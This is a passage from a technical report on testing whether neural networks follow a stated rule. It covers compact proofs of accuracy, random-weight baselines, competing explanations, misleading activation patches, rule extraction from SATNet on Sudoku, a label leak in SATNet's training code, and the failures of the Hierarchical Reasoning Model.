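All these tests use samples of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove statements about every input in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest got most of the attention, and they copied whatever they attended to.

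The researchers wrote programs that take a model's weights and calculate a lower bound on its accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs. They proved that this bound is valid for any weights. A bad explanation can therefore lead to a useless guarantee, such as an accuracy of "at least 0%", but not a false one.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
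| Use the structure of attention | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding how the model works shortens the proof by reducing the number of cases to check. Attention takes a weighted average, so different small numbers cannot combine to cause an error that none of them could cause alone. For example, if the model is right whenever the input contains 50, ends in 20 and has only 7s or only 31s in the remaining places, it must also be right on 50, 7, 31, 20. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

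Understanding the model also makes the guarantee tighter, because the proof has to use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. If the right answer leads by 10 points and the unexplained parts can shift the scores by at most 4, the model is certain to give the right answer. But if the analyst knows only that two unexplained parts can each shift the scores by 6, the proof has to allow for a shift of 12 and can't guarantee the answer, even if the two parts always cancel out in practice.

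Gross and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in their models. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention was closer to the simple pattern. They also found that the unexplained parts added up. When they approximated three successive matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened in a one-layer model, so it is a serious obstacle to proofs about large models.

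A high guaranteed accuracy is evidence that the model follows the explanation only if proving the guarantee takes little computation. Trying every input gives the best guarantee without using any explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this reason, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

### Why no method can check every rule quickly

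Wurm showed that checking rules against ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, which explains why proving that a network follows a rule requires help from an explanation. The argument turns 3SAT into a question about a rule. 3SAT is like 2-SAT but with three conditions per clause, and nobody knows a fast method that works on every formula.

Given any 3SAT formula, Wurm builds a ReLU network as follows:

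1. Each variable is an input between 0 and 1. Two units represent "true" and "false". When the input is 1, the "true" unit outputs 1 and the "false" unit 0, and when the input is 0, the reverse.
2. Each clause has a small group of units that adds up its three conditions and caps the total at 1. The result is 1 if any of the conditions holds.
3. The output adds up the results for all q clauses, subtracts q − 1, and replaces anything negative with 0. It is 1 if every clause holds and 0 if any clause fails.

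Inputs between 0 and 1 are not a problem, because if one gives an output of 1, rounding it to zeros and ones gives a solution to the formula.

The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" holds exactly when the formula has no solution. A program that could quickly check any rule against any network could therefore quickly solve any 3SAT problem.

This result describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. A short demonstration can always refute a false rule, because listing which units are on and off reduces the rest to linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. There may be no similarly short way to confirm a true rule. If no fast method exists, a checker that always finishes quickly and never approves a false rule must leave some true rules unconfirmed. Compact proofs have this limitation, since they sometimes give a low guarantee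 for an accurate model.

### Explanations of random networks

Some methods produce plausible explanations even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses did not correct for the large number of comparisons, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for AI, applying the whole method to a network with random weights.

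Researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, a language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Among probes for parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

The other layers may still contain information. Random layers scramble the words without erasing them, and the words alone reveal a lot about sentiment and grammar. Comparing the trained network with random networks, rather than with guessing, separates what it computed from what was already in the input.

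To calculate the chance of such a result under random weights, the researchers use

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, just under the conventional 5% limit. For large models, randomising a single layer or shuffling the labels takes less compute, though each tests something slightly different.

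Interchange interventions have the same weakness. The paper cites a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for aligning an algorithm with a network's activations can, in general, find explanations of random networks. If the translation between activations and rule is complicated enough, it can do the computation that the analyst credits to the network. An analyst should therefore keep the translation simple and run the same search on random networks.

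### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even in a trained network, more than one explanation can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. There are several ways to compute it, including "at least one is on, but not both" and "the first is on and the second off, or the reverse".

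The researchers searched for every part of the network that could compute XOR on its own and found 85. They then listed the ways to read the units in each part as logic gates and found over 45,000 readings that fitted the activations. They also started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network where every swap gave the predicted output. They found 159 such places, including matches for both algorithms.

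These numbers are large partly because a unit can often be read in several ways. If a unit adds two on/off inputs, its value is 0, 1 or 2. Counting 1 and 2 as "true" makes it an "or" gate, while counting only 2 as "true" makes it an "and" gate.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. With five units per layer instead of two, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, perhaps because this left less spare capacity. XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so there is little data to rule out explanations. A richer task should help, but it may not be enough. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 parts of the last few layers that each reproduced those layers' output.

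*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example of how a better test can settle such a dispute. Units A and B both copy the input, and the output is "A or B". Switching off either unit leaves the output unchanged, so that test cannot show which unit the output depends on. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the output 1, so A affects the output. The same test on B shows that B does too. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

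Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if the analyst only wants to predict or control the model. But to claim that the model follows one particular rule, the analyst needs evidence against the others.

### When a patch opens an unused path

Changing a single direction in the activations can also give misleading results. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that this change can activate a dormant pathway, a route through the network that normally plays no part in the behaviour.

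An invented network shows how. It has three activations:

- u records some fact as 1 or −1 but has no effect on the output.
- r records the same fact and does affect the output.
- d is 0 on every real input but would affect the output if it changed.

The output is r + 2d. An analyst patches the direction that combines u and d equally.

| Run | u | d | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
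| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base, with the direction patched | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The base and source runs differ by 2 in u and not at all in d. The patch splits that difference equally between them, which pushes d to a value it never normally takes. The model actually uses r, which the analyst did not patch, but the output still changes to match the source, so the patched direction appears to be where the model stores the fact it uses. Patching u and d separately reveals the mistake, because neither patch changes the output.

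Méloux and colleagues also describe a 2024 reply from researchers whose method searches for such directions. The researchers argued, among other things, that the explanations it finds are still useful because they help people predict and control the model. They think the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Their argument is a fair defence of using the method to steer a model, but it doesn't support a claim about which steps the model follows on ordinary inputs, because the patched route in the example above is not one of them.

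### Three accounts of the same networks

Researchers have explained one family of small networks three times, and each new explanation revealed gaps in the earlier ones. The networks receive two permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects and have to name the single permutation that results from carrying out one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which still uses this task, trains on 40% of the pairs and tests on the rest.

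*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that these networks represent each permutation as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and convert the product back into a permutation. The paper gave four lines of evidence, including correlations between the network's output scores and the scores the algorithm would produce.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup but found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their own account equally well. In that account, groups of neurons compute, for example, whether the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. Suppose the first permutation moves object 1 to place k, and the second moves whatever is in place m to place 5. The combined permutation then moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when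 k = m. A neuron can check this by adding a number for k to a number for −m, which gives 0 when they match. The results of 25 such checks identify the combined permutation.

Stander and colleagues tested the account by changing the networks in several ways.

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Exchange the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% |
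| Reverse the signs of both | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% |

The account explains these results. Reversing one sign turns k − m into k + m, which no longer tests for a match, while reversing both gives m − k, which still does. ReLU outputs 0 for every negative total as well as for a match, but the absolute value is 0 only for a match. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value even reduced the networks' loss.

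In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then made the same kinds of change to a network that they knew could not fit this account, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing these tests supported it only weakly.

Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier papers had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons worked together. They found that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, and that the network needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. This explained why networks learned one kind of matrix more often than another of the same size, because the first needs at least 25 neurons and the second at least 100.

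Wu and colleagues turned the explanations into compact proofs and tried them on 100 networks. The proof based on Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The proof based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them and took about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these turned out not to fit the new account. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

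The 0% result does not refute the older account, because it depends on how the informal explanation was translated into a proof, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation may have been too pessimistic. But in attempting the proof, they did find gaps in their own explanation, even though every network they examined had the neuron patterns that the two earlier papers described.

### What a report on a rule should include

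A reader needs the following to judge a claim that a model follows a rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several of these, and the others come from the cases above.

- The exact claim: which inputs it covers, what counts as a match, and whether it concerns only the answers or also the steps.
- The rival rules that the analyst considered, with results on the inputs or swaps that separate them. If several rules pass every test, the report should list them all.
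- Error rates for each step alone and for all the steps together, plus a description of the cases that failed.
- Every choice made in translating between the rule and the activations, and how the results change without it. The boost from 0.5 to 2 in the 2-SAT study is a good example.
- The same analysis on at least 20 networks with random weights.
- The same interventions on a network that is known not to follow the rule, if one is available.
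- For each patched direction, the effect of patching its parts separately and of patching random directions by the same amount.
- Results from several training runs, including the number of networks that the rule did not fit.
- For a small network, a guaranteed accuracy and the time needed to prove it, next to the time needed to try every input.

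## Testing whether the extracted rule is correct

To test whether an extracted rule is correct, the analyst compares it with the ground truth rather than with the model. Sudoku is well suited to this because its rules fully specify what counts as a correct solution. The most thorough example uses SATNet, a network layer that learns logical constraints from solved puzzles.

### What SATNet learns

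Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019) designed the layer in *SATNet* to solve MaxSAT problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. In an ordinary satisfiability problem, such as 2-SAT, every clause must hold. SATNet has to learn the clauses from examples. A Sudoku grid enters the layer as on/off variables, one for each digit in each cell (729 for a 9×9 grid). The clues fix some of the variables and the layer fills in the rest, without information about which cells share a row, column or box.

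After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. The researchers then rearranged the variables in every puzzle in the same way, so that the input no longer reflected the layout of the grid, and again got 98.3%. They concluded that SATNet "can truly learn the logical relationships" between variables. The second experiment rules out shortcuts based on layout, but neither score shows which constraints SATNet learned, or whether a faulty constraint caused the errors in the remaining 1.7%.

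The layer represents each variable by an arrow of length 1, because training works by small adjustments and on/off values can't change gradually. One extra arrow stands for "true". A variable is on if its arrow points the same way as the truth arrow, and off if it points the opposite way. If the two arrows are at a right angle, on and off are equally likely. The layer also has auxiliary variables, which don't represent any cell and serve as working memory.

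The learned weights form a matrix S, with a row for each clause and a column for each variable. Multiplying S by its own transpose gives a matrix C = SᵀS, which has one number for each pair of variables. The layer turns the arrows to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ cᵢⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is 1 when two arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Why rounding failed

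In a handwritten formula, an entry of S is 1 if the variable appears in the clause, −1 if it appears with "not", and 0 if it is absent. Training produces numbers in between, and rounding them can fail to recover the clauses. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) took a SATNet that solved 99.89% of its 4×4 Sudoku test puzzles, tried every possible cut-off for rounding, and gave each resulting formula to an exact solver. The solver did not solve any of the test puzzles with any of the formulas.

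The researchers also did the reverse and wrote the true rules of 4×4 Sudoku into S. SATNet then solved only 53.95% of the test puzzles, far fewer than with its learned weights. The error was in treating S as a list of clauses, so the earlier result does not show that the network had learned no proper rules.

Parity is an example of this problem. Suppose z must be on when exactly one of x and y is on, and off otherwise. Four clauses express this, each ruling out one wrong combination. Any two of the three variables have the same sign in two of the clauses and opposite signs in the other two, so their entry in C is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. The entries for the truth arrow also cancel. The layer uses only C to place the arrows, so it gets no information from this correct set of clauses in S.

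### Reading C as statements about equality

Li and colleagues therefore extracted the rule from C. For variables that are fully on or off, vᵢ · vⱼ is 1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ. Making the sum small is then the same as making this total large:

Σ −2cᵢⱼ × (1 if variables i and j are equal, otherwise 0)

Each number in C becomes a weighted statement that two variables are equal. A positive weight rewards equality and a negative weight penalises it. Because the truth variable is always on, the statement "x equals true" means that x is on.

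In an example using the three switches from the start of the report, each pair of switches in the same position has a weight of −1, and each switch that is on has a weight of 2. With two switches on, one pair is in the same position, so the total is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3.

| Switches on | Total, with 2 for each switch on | Total, with 1 for each switch on |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | −3 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
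| Two | 3 | 1 |
| Three | 3 | 0 |

In the middle column, the highest total occurs whenever at least two switches are on. Lowering the weight from 2 to 1 gives the last column, where the highest total occurs only when exactly two are on.

Li and colleagues proved that, with enough auxiliary variables, statements of this kind can express any rule in propositional logic, the logic of on/off variables. The parity rule needs at least one auxiliary variable. When the researchers wrote this rule into C with auxiliary variables, SATNet solved the task perfectly.

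The last step is to convert the statements into a standard format that existing solvers accept, called weighted MaxSAT. Some clauses in this format are hard, meaning that they must hold, and the others earn points. For a statement "a equals b" with a positive weight w, the conversion adds a variable d and three clauses:

- Hard: if d is on and a is on, then b is on.
- Hard: if d is on and b is on, then a is on.
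- Worth w points: d is on.

The solver can get the points only by setting a and b equal. For a negative weight, the hard clauses force d on whenever a and b are equal, and the solver gets points when d is off.

### Three standards of agreement

The true rules of Sudoku divide completed grids into valid and invalid ones, whereas the extracted formula gives every grid a total weight. To compare the two, Li and colleagues treat each as a function that takes some clues and returns a completed grid. The formula returns the grid with the highest weight that fits the clues. They define two kinds of functional equivalence:

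- **Unique functional equivalence:** whenever the clues have exactly one correct solution, the formula has exactly one best grid, and it is that solution.
- **General functional equivalence:** whenever the clues have at least one correct solution, every best grid is a correct solution.

Unique equivalence can be a weak requirement. Suppose a puzzle has only two cells, which must hold different digits from 1 to 3. A clue in one cell leaves two possible digits for the other, so no puzzle has a unique solution. Any formula then satisfies unique equivalence, and only general equivalence would rule out one that prefers equal digits.

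Checking general equivalence directly means going through every set of clues, so Li and colleagues give a sufficient condition that is often easier to check. The condition is that every valid assignment has a weight above a single threshold θ and every invalid one has a weight below it. A valid solution then outweighs every invalid one, whatever the clues are.

Take the rule "x and y differ", with a penalty of 1 when they are equal.

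| x | y | Weight | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | no |

A threshold of −0.5 separates right from wrong, so this formula is generally equivalent to the rule.

A formula can fail the threshold condition and still be generally equivalent. Suppose the task is to complete a partial setting so that at least two switches are on. The faulty switch formula's best completion has exactly two on whenever the given switches allow it, which is always a correct answer. But no threshold separates valid settings from invalid ones, because three switches on (valid) and one switch on (invalid) both total 0. The formula can therefore be used to produce an answer, but not to check whether someone else's answer is valid.

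### Results on 4×4 Sudoku

Li and colleagues listed every 4×4 puzzle that has a unique solution and no redundant clues, 85,632 in total. They used nine tenths of the puzzles for training and the rest for testing. SATNet's 99.89% accuracy on the test puzzles corresponds to about nine wrong answers. An exact solver using the extracted formula solved every test puzzle. Measured on the answers to these puzzles, the formula therefore had 99.89% fidelity to SATNet and 100% correctness.

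They also confirmed unique equivalence, which is a stronger result than the test score. Checking the puzzles that need every clue to have a unique solution is enough, because any other puzzle with a unique solution is one of those puzzles with extra clues. Adding clues that agree with the best grid only rules out other grids, so it remains the best.

To meet the threshold condition, the researchers had to add by hand the rule that no cell may contain more than one digit. The proof of general equivalence therefore covers the learned formula only together with this rule. For three simpler tasks (parity, adding binary numbers, and counting symbols), they could check all the inputs and confirmed general equivalence without adding a rule.

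None of this depends on how the network got its weights. Only 288 completed 4×4 grids exist, so memorizing them could explain much of a network's test score, but it could not explain why the formula matches the correct answer on all 85,632 puzzles.

### Right rules, wrong answers

The exact solver and the network used the same learned weights, so the network's nine or so mistakes came from how it solved the formula. Its arrows can settle in positions that correspond to no on/off answer. For example, when three on/off variables should all differ from one another, at least two must still be equal, so the lowest possible sum of their pairwise products is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Three arrows at 120° to each other reach a lower sum of −1.5, with −0.5 for each pair. When the layer turns such arrows back into on/off values, its answer can be worse than the one an exact solver would find.

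Repairing the weights also removed these errors. Li and colleagues took a version of SATNet that learns C itself and added the rule of one digit per cell to C. The network then solved every test puzzle.

Li and colleagues could not complete the check on 9×9 Sudoku, where the extracted formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses. Two solvers ran for hours without verifying the formula or finding a counterexample. The network solved 88.30% of the test puzzles, compared with 98.3% for Wang and colleagues on the same data. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two groups read the output. Wang and colleagues' code in effect forced each cell to take exactly one digit, while Li and colleagues rounded each variable separately.

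Instead, the researchers compared each of the network's wrong grids with the correct one, using the same values for the auxiliary variables. The correct grid always had the higher weight, so the wrong grids were not the best ones under the network's formula. Imperfect solving was therefore at least part of the problem. This does not show that the formula is right, because some third grid could have a higher weight than both.

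### A 9×9 rule that can be read off

Checking is much easier when the extracted rule has the same form as the ground truth. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, trained a small network that takes the positions of two cells and outputs a 9×9 table of penalties, one for each pair of digits the cells might hold. An exact solver then looks for the grid with the lowest total penalty. In a 9×9 Sudoku, 810 pairs of cells share a row, column or box. The tables for those pairs should penalise equal digits and nothing else, and all other tables should be zero.

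With a standard training method, the network learned only the row rule. It was trained to predict each cell's digit from the other 80, and the rest of the row is enough to do that. Once the network had learned the row rule, it made no more mistakes, so it had no errors from which to learn the column and box rules. It then failed completely on real puzzles. Defresne and colleagues solved the problem by ignoring ten randomly chosen cells for each prediction, which made the other rules necessary.

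To turn the costs into strict rules, the researchers went through them from highest to lowest. They banned each combination that never appeared in the training solutions, and stopped when a ban would cause a contradiction. The result was exactly the 810 true constraints. This establishes that the extracted rules are correct for every 9×9 puzzle, which no test score could do. The network needed only 100 training puzzles, but it was designed on the assumption that every rule concerns a pair of cells. This is true of Sudoku, but the method would miss a rule that involved three cells at once.

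### Labels that leaked into training

Wang and colleagues also made the stronger claim that SATNet could learn to play Sudoku while an added network learned to read the digits. They gave the system pictures of puzzles with handwritten digits and trained the two parts together on the solutions. It solved 63.2% of new puzzles, apparently having learned both tasks.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found a flaw in the training code, which compared the system's whole output with the solution, including the cells that contained clues. SATNet does not change clues, so its output for those cells was the digit reader's prediction. The comparison therefore gave the digit reader the correct label for each picture.

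Leaving the clue cells out of the comparison reduced accuracy to 0%, even on the training puzzles. Even with the leak, eight of ten training runs failed. In the two that worked, the reader learned the digits from the leaked labels before SATNet learned Sudoku.

The leak did not affect puzzles given as digits, because the copied clues in those puzzles already match the solution. SATNet scored 97.6% on them with or without the clue cells. The leak therefore invalidates the claim that SATNet learned to connect pictures with digits on its own, but not the finding that it learned about Sudoku from digits.

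In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) did this without the leaked labels. They first sorted the pictures into nine groups by appearance, then had the system learn which group was which digit while it learned the puzzle. This method scored 64.8%, close to the 66.5% they measured for the original system with the leak. The method worked only if the sorting was at least about 88% accurate, and four of ten sorting runs fell short. They also traced the failed training runs to correctable problems in the code.

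Their system still scored 0% on a harder set of puzzles, according to *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023). The same paper reports that a different kind of network reached 93.5% on the original pictures without leaked labels.

Correct rules can make up for misread digits. In Defresne and colleagues' picture experiment, the solver would have got at most 73% of grids right if it had used every digit as read. It got 92% to 93% right because misread digits often break the rules of Sudoku, which allowed it to correct many of these errors.

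### Choosing a method

| Method | When it is possible | What a clean result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | The rule and the truth have the same form | The rule is correct on every input |
| Enumeration | There are few enough inputs to list | The rule is correct on every input listed |
| Solver-based proof | Both can be written as formulas, and the solver finishes | The rule meets the standard that the analyst wrote down |
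| Search for counterexamples | Always | The search found no error |

Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as puzzles get larger. There are about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed 9×9 grids, and checking a billion per second would take over 200,000 years, even without checking the many puzzles that lead to each grid. Symmetry can reduce the number of checks. The digits of a 4×4 puzzle can be relabelled in 24 ways, all giving equivalent puzzles, so only 3,568 of the 85,632 puzzles need checking. But this is safe only if the extracted rule treats all digits alike, as the true rule does. The analyst has to check that separately, because learned weights need not be symmetrical.

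For a solver-based proof, the analyst describes an error and has the solver search for one. To test the threshold condition, the solver looks for an invalid grid that weighs at least as much as a valid one. If it proves that no such pair exists, the condition holds. Auxiliary variables complicate the search because each grid should have the best setting of them. If the solver finds a pair, the analyst should then look for actual clues that lead to a wrong answer, since a pair doesn't always produce one, as the faulty switch formula showed. If the solver times out, the test gives no evidence either way.

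When neither approach is feasible, the search for counterexamples should concentrate on inputs that would expose a missing constraint. One example is a full grid whose first row is 1 to 9, with each following row shifted one place to the left. Every row and column is valid, but the top left box repeats 2, 3 and 4, so a rule that lacks the box constraint would wrongly accept the grid.

Puzzles with few clues are also useful, because with many clues a rule that is missing some constraints can often still determine the right answer. No Sudoku with a unique solution has fewer than 17 clues. Defresne and colleagues report that one neural solver solved at least 99.2% of puzzles with about 34 clues on average, but only 0.2% of those with 17. Hard puzzles also require more search, so a neural solver's failure may not mean that it has learned a wrong rule. Running the extracted rule with an exact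 solver removes that ambiguity.

Someone who only needs correct answers can check each answer instead of the rule. A program can check a completed Sudoku by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains nine different digits. The position paper *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) recommends building in explicit checks of this kind, or solvers, when people can write the constraints down, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and errors have serious consequences.

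### Inputs with several valid answers, or none

A Sudoku with 16 clues never has exactly one solution. One such puzzle can have as many as 10,000 solutions, and two of those solutions can differ in 61 cells, according to *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces* (Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues, 2020). So a tester should check that an answer fits the clues and obeys the rules, not that it matches a stored solution.

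A model may also do badly on these inputs for a reason unrelated to the constraints. Nandwani and colleagues tested a network that solved 96% of puzzles with one solution but fewer than 25% of those with several. The network chooses the digits for all cells at once, without coordinating the choices. Suppose x and y must differ and neither is given. Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are correct, so training on both teaches the network that each variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it then picks each value separately, it may answer (0, 0), which was not in any training example.

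The analyst should decide how much to require of an extracted rule. If the rule only has to produce an answer, general equivalence is enough. If it has to recognise every valid answer, the analyst needs the threshold condition or a complete list of the solutions the rule allows. Defresne and colleagues could produce such a list for any test puzzle with several solutions, because their extracted constraints were strict.

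Contradictory clues, such as two 5s in one row, need a separate test. No valid grid exists for them, but a weighted formula still has a best grid, and neither kind of functional equivalence restricts what the formula returns. If the threshold condition holds, the contradiction can be detected because the best grid's weight is below θ.

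## Finding wrong rules without extracting them

Researchers cannot always extract a rule from a model and check it. The formula from SATNet for 9×9 Sudoku was too large for either solver to verify, and the decompiler found no program for several transformers that handled longer inputs well. A tester can still show that such a model has learned a wrong rule by identifying a property that every correct rule must have and showing that the model lacks it.

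In the switch task, the right answer is "yes" when at least two switches are on, so turning on one more switch can never change the right answer from "yes" to "no". The faulty model breaks this requirement when the third switch comes on. A tester can find this error without an answer key by comparing two of the model's answers.

Passing a test proves much less than failing one. Swapping two switches must also leave the answer unchanged, and the faulty rule meets that requirement because "exactly two" treats all the switches alike. A tester therefore needs several requirements, chosen to catch different wrong rules.

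### Puzzles that should be too easy to fail

A correct method for hard Sudokus also solves easy ones. If only one cell is empty, its digit is the one missing from the row.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network from 2025, solves 55.0% of the very hard puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme collection. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and runs the state and the puzzle through the same layers up to 16 times, without writing any intermediate text. After each run, called a segment, an output layer can turn the state into a completed grid.

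In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) gave HRM puzzles made by blanking a single row or cell of a finished grid. The model held a stable answer only about 75% of the time. Often it reached the right grid within a segment or two and then changed it to a wrong one. Less often, it failed to find the right grid at all, even with one cell missing. HRM outputs all 81 cells anew, so it can also overwrite the clues.

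No correct Sudoku rule behaves like this. By contrast, the Sudoku transformer trained on solver traces has neurons that pick out cells with a single candidate.

### Fixed points

The easy puzzles also break an assumption behind HRM's training. Its designers assumed that a state with the correct solution would be a *fixed point*, which further segments don't change. Write F for one segment, x for the puzzle and z for the state. Each segment replaces z with F(z, x), so z is a fixed point if F(z, x) = z. For example, if F(z) = 0.5z + 1, then starting from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is a fixed point because F(2) = 2.

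They needed this assumption to justify a shortcut. Calculating how each weight affected the result through every earlier segment takes a lot of computation, so training includes only the weight's effect within the latest step. For example, if F(z) = az + b, the fixed point is b/(1 − a). A small increase in b moves the fixed point by 1/(1 − a) times as much, but the shortcut gives a factor of 1. The true factor is 1.11 when a is 0.1, so the shortcut is nearly right, but it rises to 2 when a is 0.5. If the state keeps changing after the model has found the correct solution, the state was not at a fixed point, and the justification does not apply.

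Ren and Liu attribute the failures to the training puzzles, which were all extremely hard. Every segment learned to produce the full solution of a hard puzzle, and nearly finished boards appeared only late in training, once earlier segments could produce them. To fix this, they added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The model then stopped failing on simple puzzles, but its accuracy on the hard puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme rose only to 59.9%.

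### Sudden jumps behind a smooth curve

On a single test puzzle, HRM's error drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never reaches zero. The error averaged over all the test puzzles hides this pattern, because it falls smoothly from one segment to the next, as if each segment improved the answer a little.

Averaging can produce a smooth curve from such jumps. Suppose each of ten puzzles has 30 wrong cells until the model solves it, and the model solves one more puzzle at every segment. The average number of wrong cells goes 30, 27, 24, 21 and so on, although no puzzle improves gradually.

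In some failures, the state wandered without settling. In others, it settled on a fixed point whose grid was wrong. Ren and Liu mapped the area around one such false fixed point. When they started the state close to the true solution, the model reached it in one or two segments, but when they started the state closer to the false fixed point, the model stayed there for many segments or for good.

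Ren and Liu also counted the conflicts in each grid by adding up the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box, so a valid grid scores 0. Along a straight path from the false fixed point to the true one, the count rose slightly and then fell to 0. A process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck at the false fixed point. They say it would be premature to conclude that HRM works by minimising this count.

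HRM gives the same output every time it runs on the same puzzle, so rerunning it cannot get it out of a false fixed point. To vary the runs, the researchers relabelled the puzzle's digits (for example, changing every 1 to a 7) and used ten versions of the network saved during training, each with different weights. They then took a vote among the answers from the runs that halted in time.

| Change to HRM | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
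|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles added to training | 59.9% |
| Vote over ten saved versions | 64.2% |
| Vote over relabelled puzzles | 73.2% |
| Both votes | 85.4% |
| Both votes and easier training puzzles | 96.9% |

The last figure is the accuracy of a vote among many runs, so it says little about the rule in any one network.

The gain from relabelling is evidence that HRM learned a wrong rule. The nine digits in Sudoku are interchangeable, so relabelling a puzzle should only relabel its solution. If that were true of HRM's answers, every run would give the same solution once the labels were changed back, and voting would leave accuracy at 55.0%. Instead, accuracy rose by 18 points, even though the training data already included transformed copies of the puzzles.

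### Whether HRM is guessing

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM appears to be "guessing" instead of "reasoning". They argue that its answers do not improve step by step, and that extra attempts help it a great deal, when they should help a careful reasoner less.

Neither argument is conclusive. A program that searches systematically, such as the solver that guesses, may also show no progress until it enters the right branch. Voting helps any method whose mistakes vary between attempts, including careful reasoning with occasional errors.

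A pure guesser would also not need to track which cells break the rules. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained linear probes to predict from HRM's state whether a cell's digit also appears elsewhere in its row, column or box. Accuracy was about 74% at the first step and 87% to 88% at the last. They describe the model as performing "constraint-aware iterative refinement".

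But removing the probes' directions from the state affected the answers no more than removing random directions. Replacing the model's entire main state with the state from a different puzzle cut the share of correct cells by up to 67 points. The state as a whole clearly affects the answers, but nobody has shown that the readable record of violations does. The removal test might have missed an effect, because removing one direction could leave other copies of the same information intact.

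The record may not track the three rules separately. The probes for rows, columns and boxes point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Rodrigues and Kang read this as a shared signal for broken constraints. It could also be a more general sign of an error in a cell, since wrong digits tend to cause all three kinds of conflict.

Their accuracy curves rise steadily, but the curves are averages over puzzles and would look the same if the model solved each puzzle in one jump rather than by gradual refinement. In individual runs, they found much the same thing as Ren and Liu, with the state settling on solved puzzles and continuing to move on failed ones.

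Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, disturbed the state at one cell and measured where the effects went. About 37% of the change stayed within the same 3×3 box, which holds 11% of the cells, and repeated updates then spread the effects further. This pattern would be expected if the model passed constraints from cell to cell, but a model that merely linked neighbouring cells would also produce it.

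The evidence therefore doesn't establish that either "guessing" or "constraint-aware refinement" describes what HRM does. Even without either description, the failures on one-cell puzzles and the effect of relabelling are enough to show that HRM's rule is not the rule of Sudoku.

### Different routes to the same place

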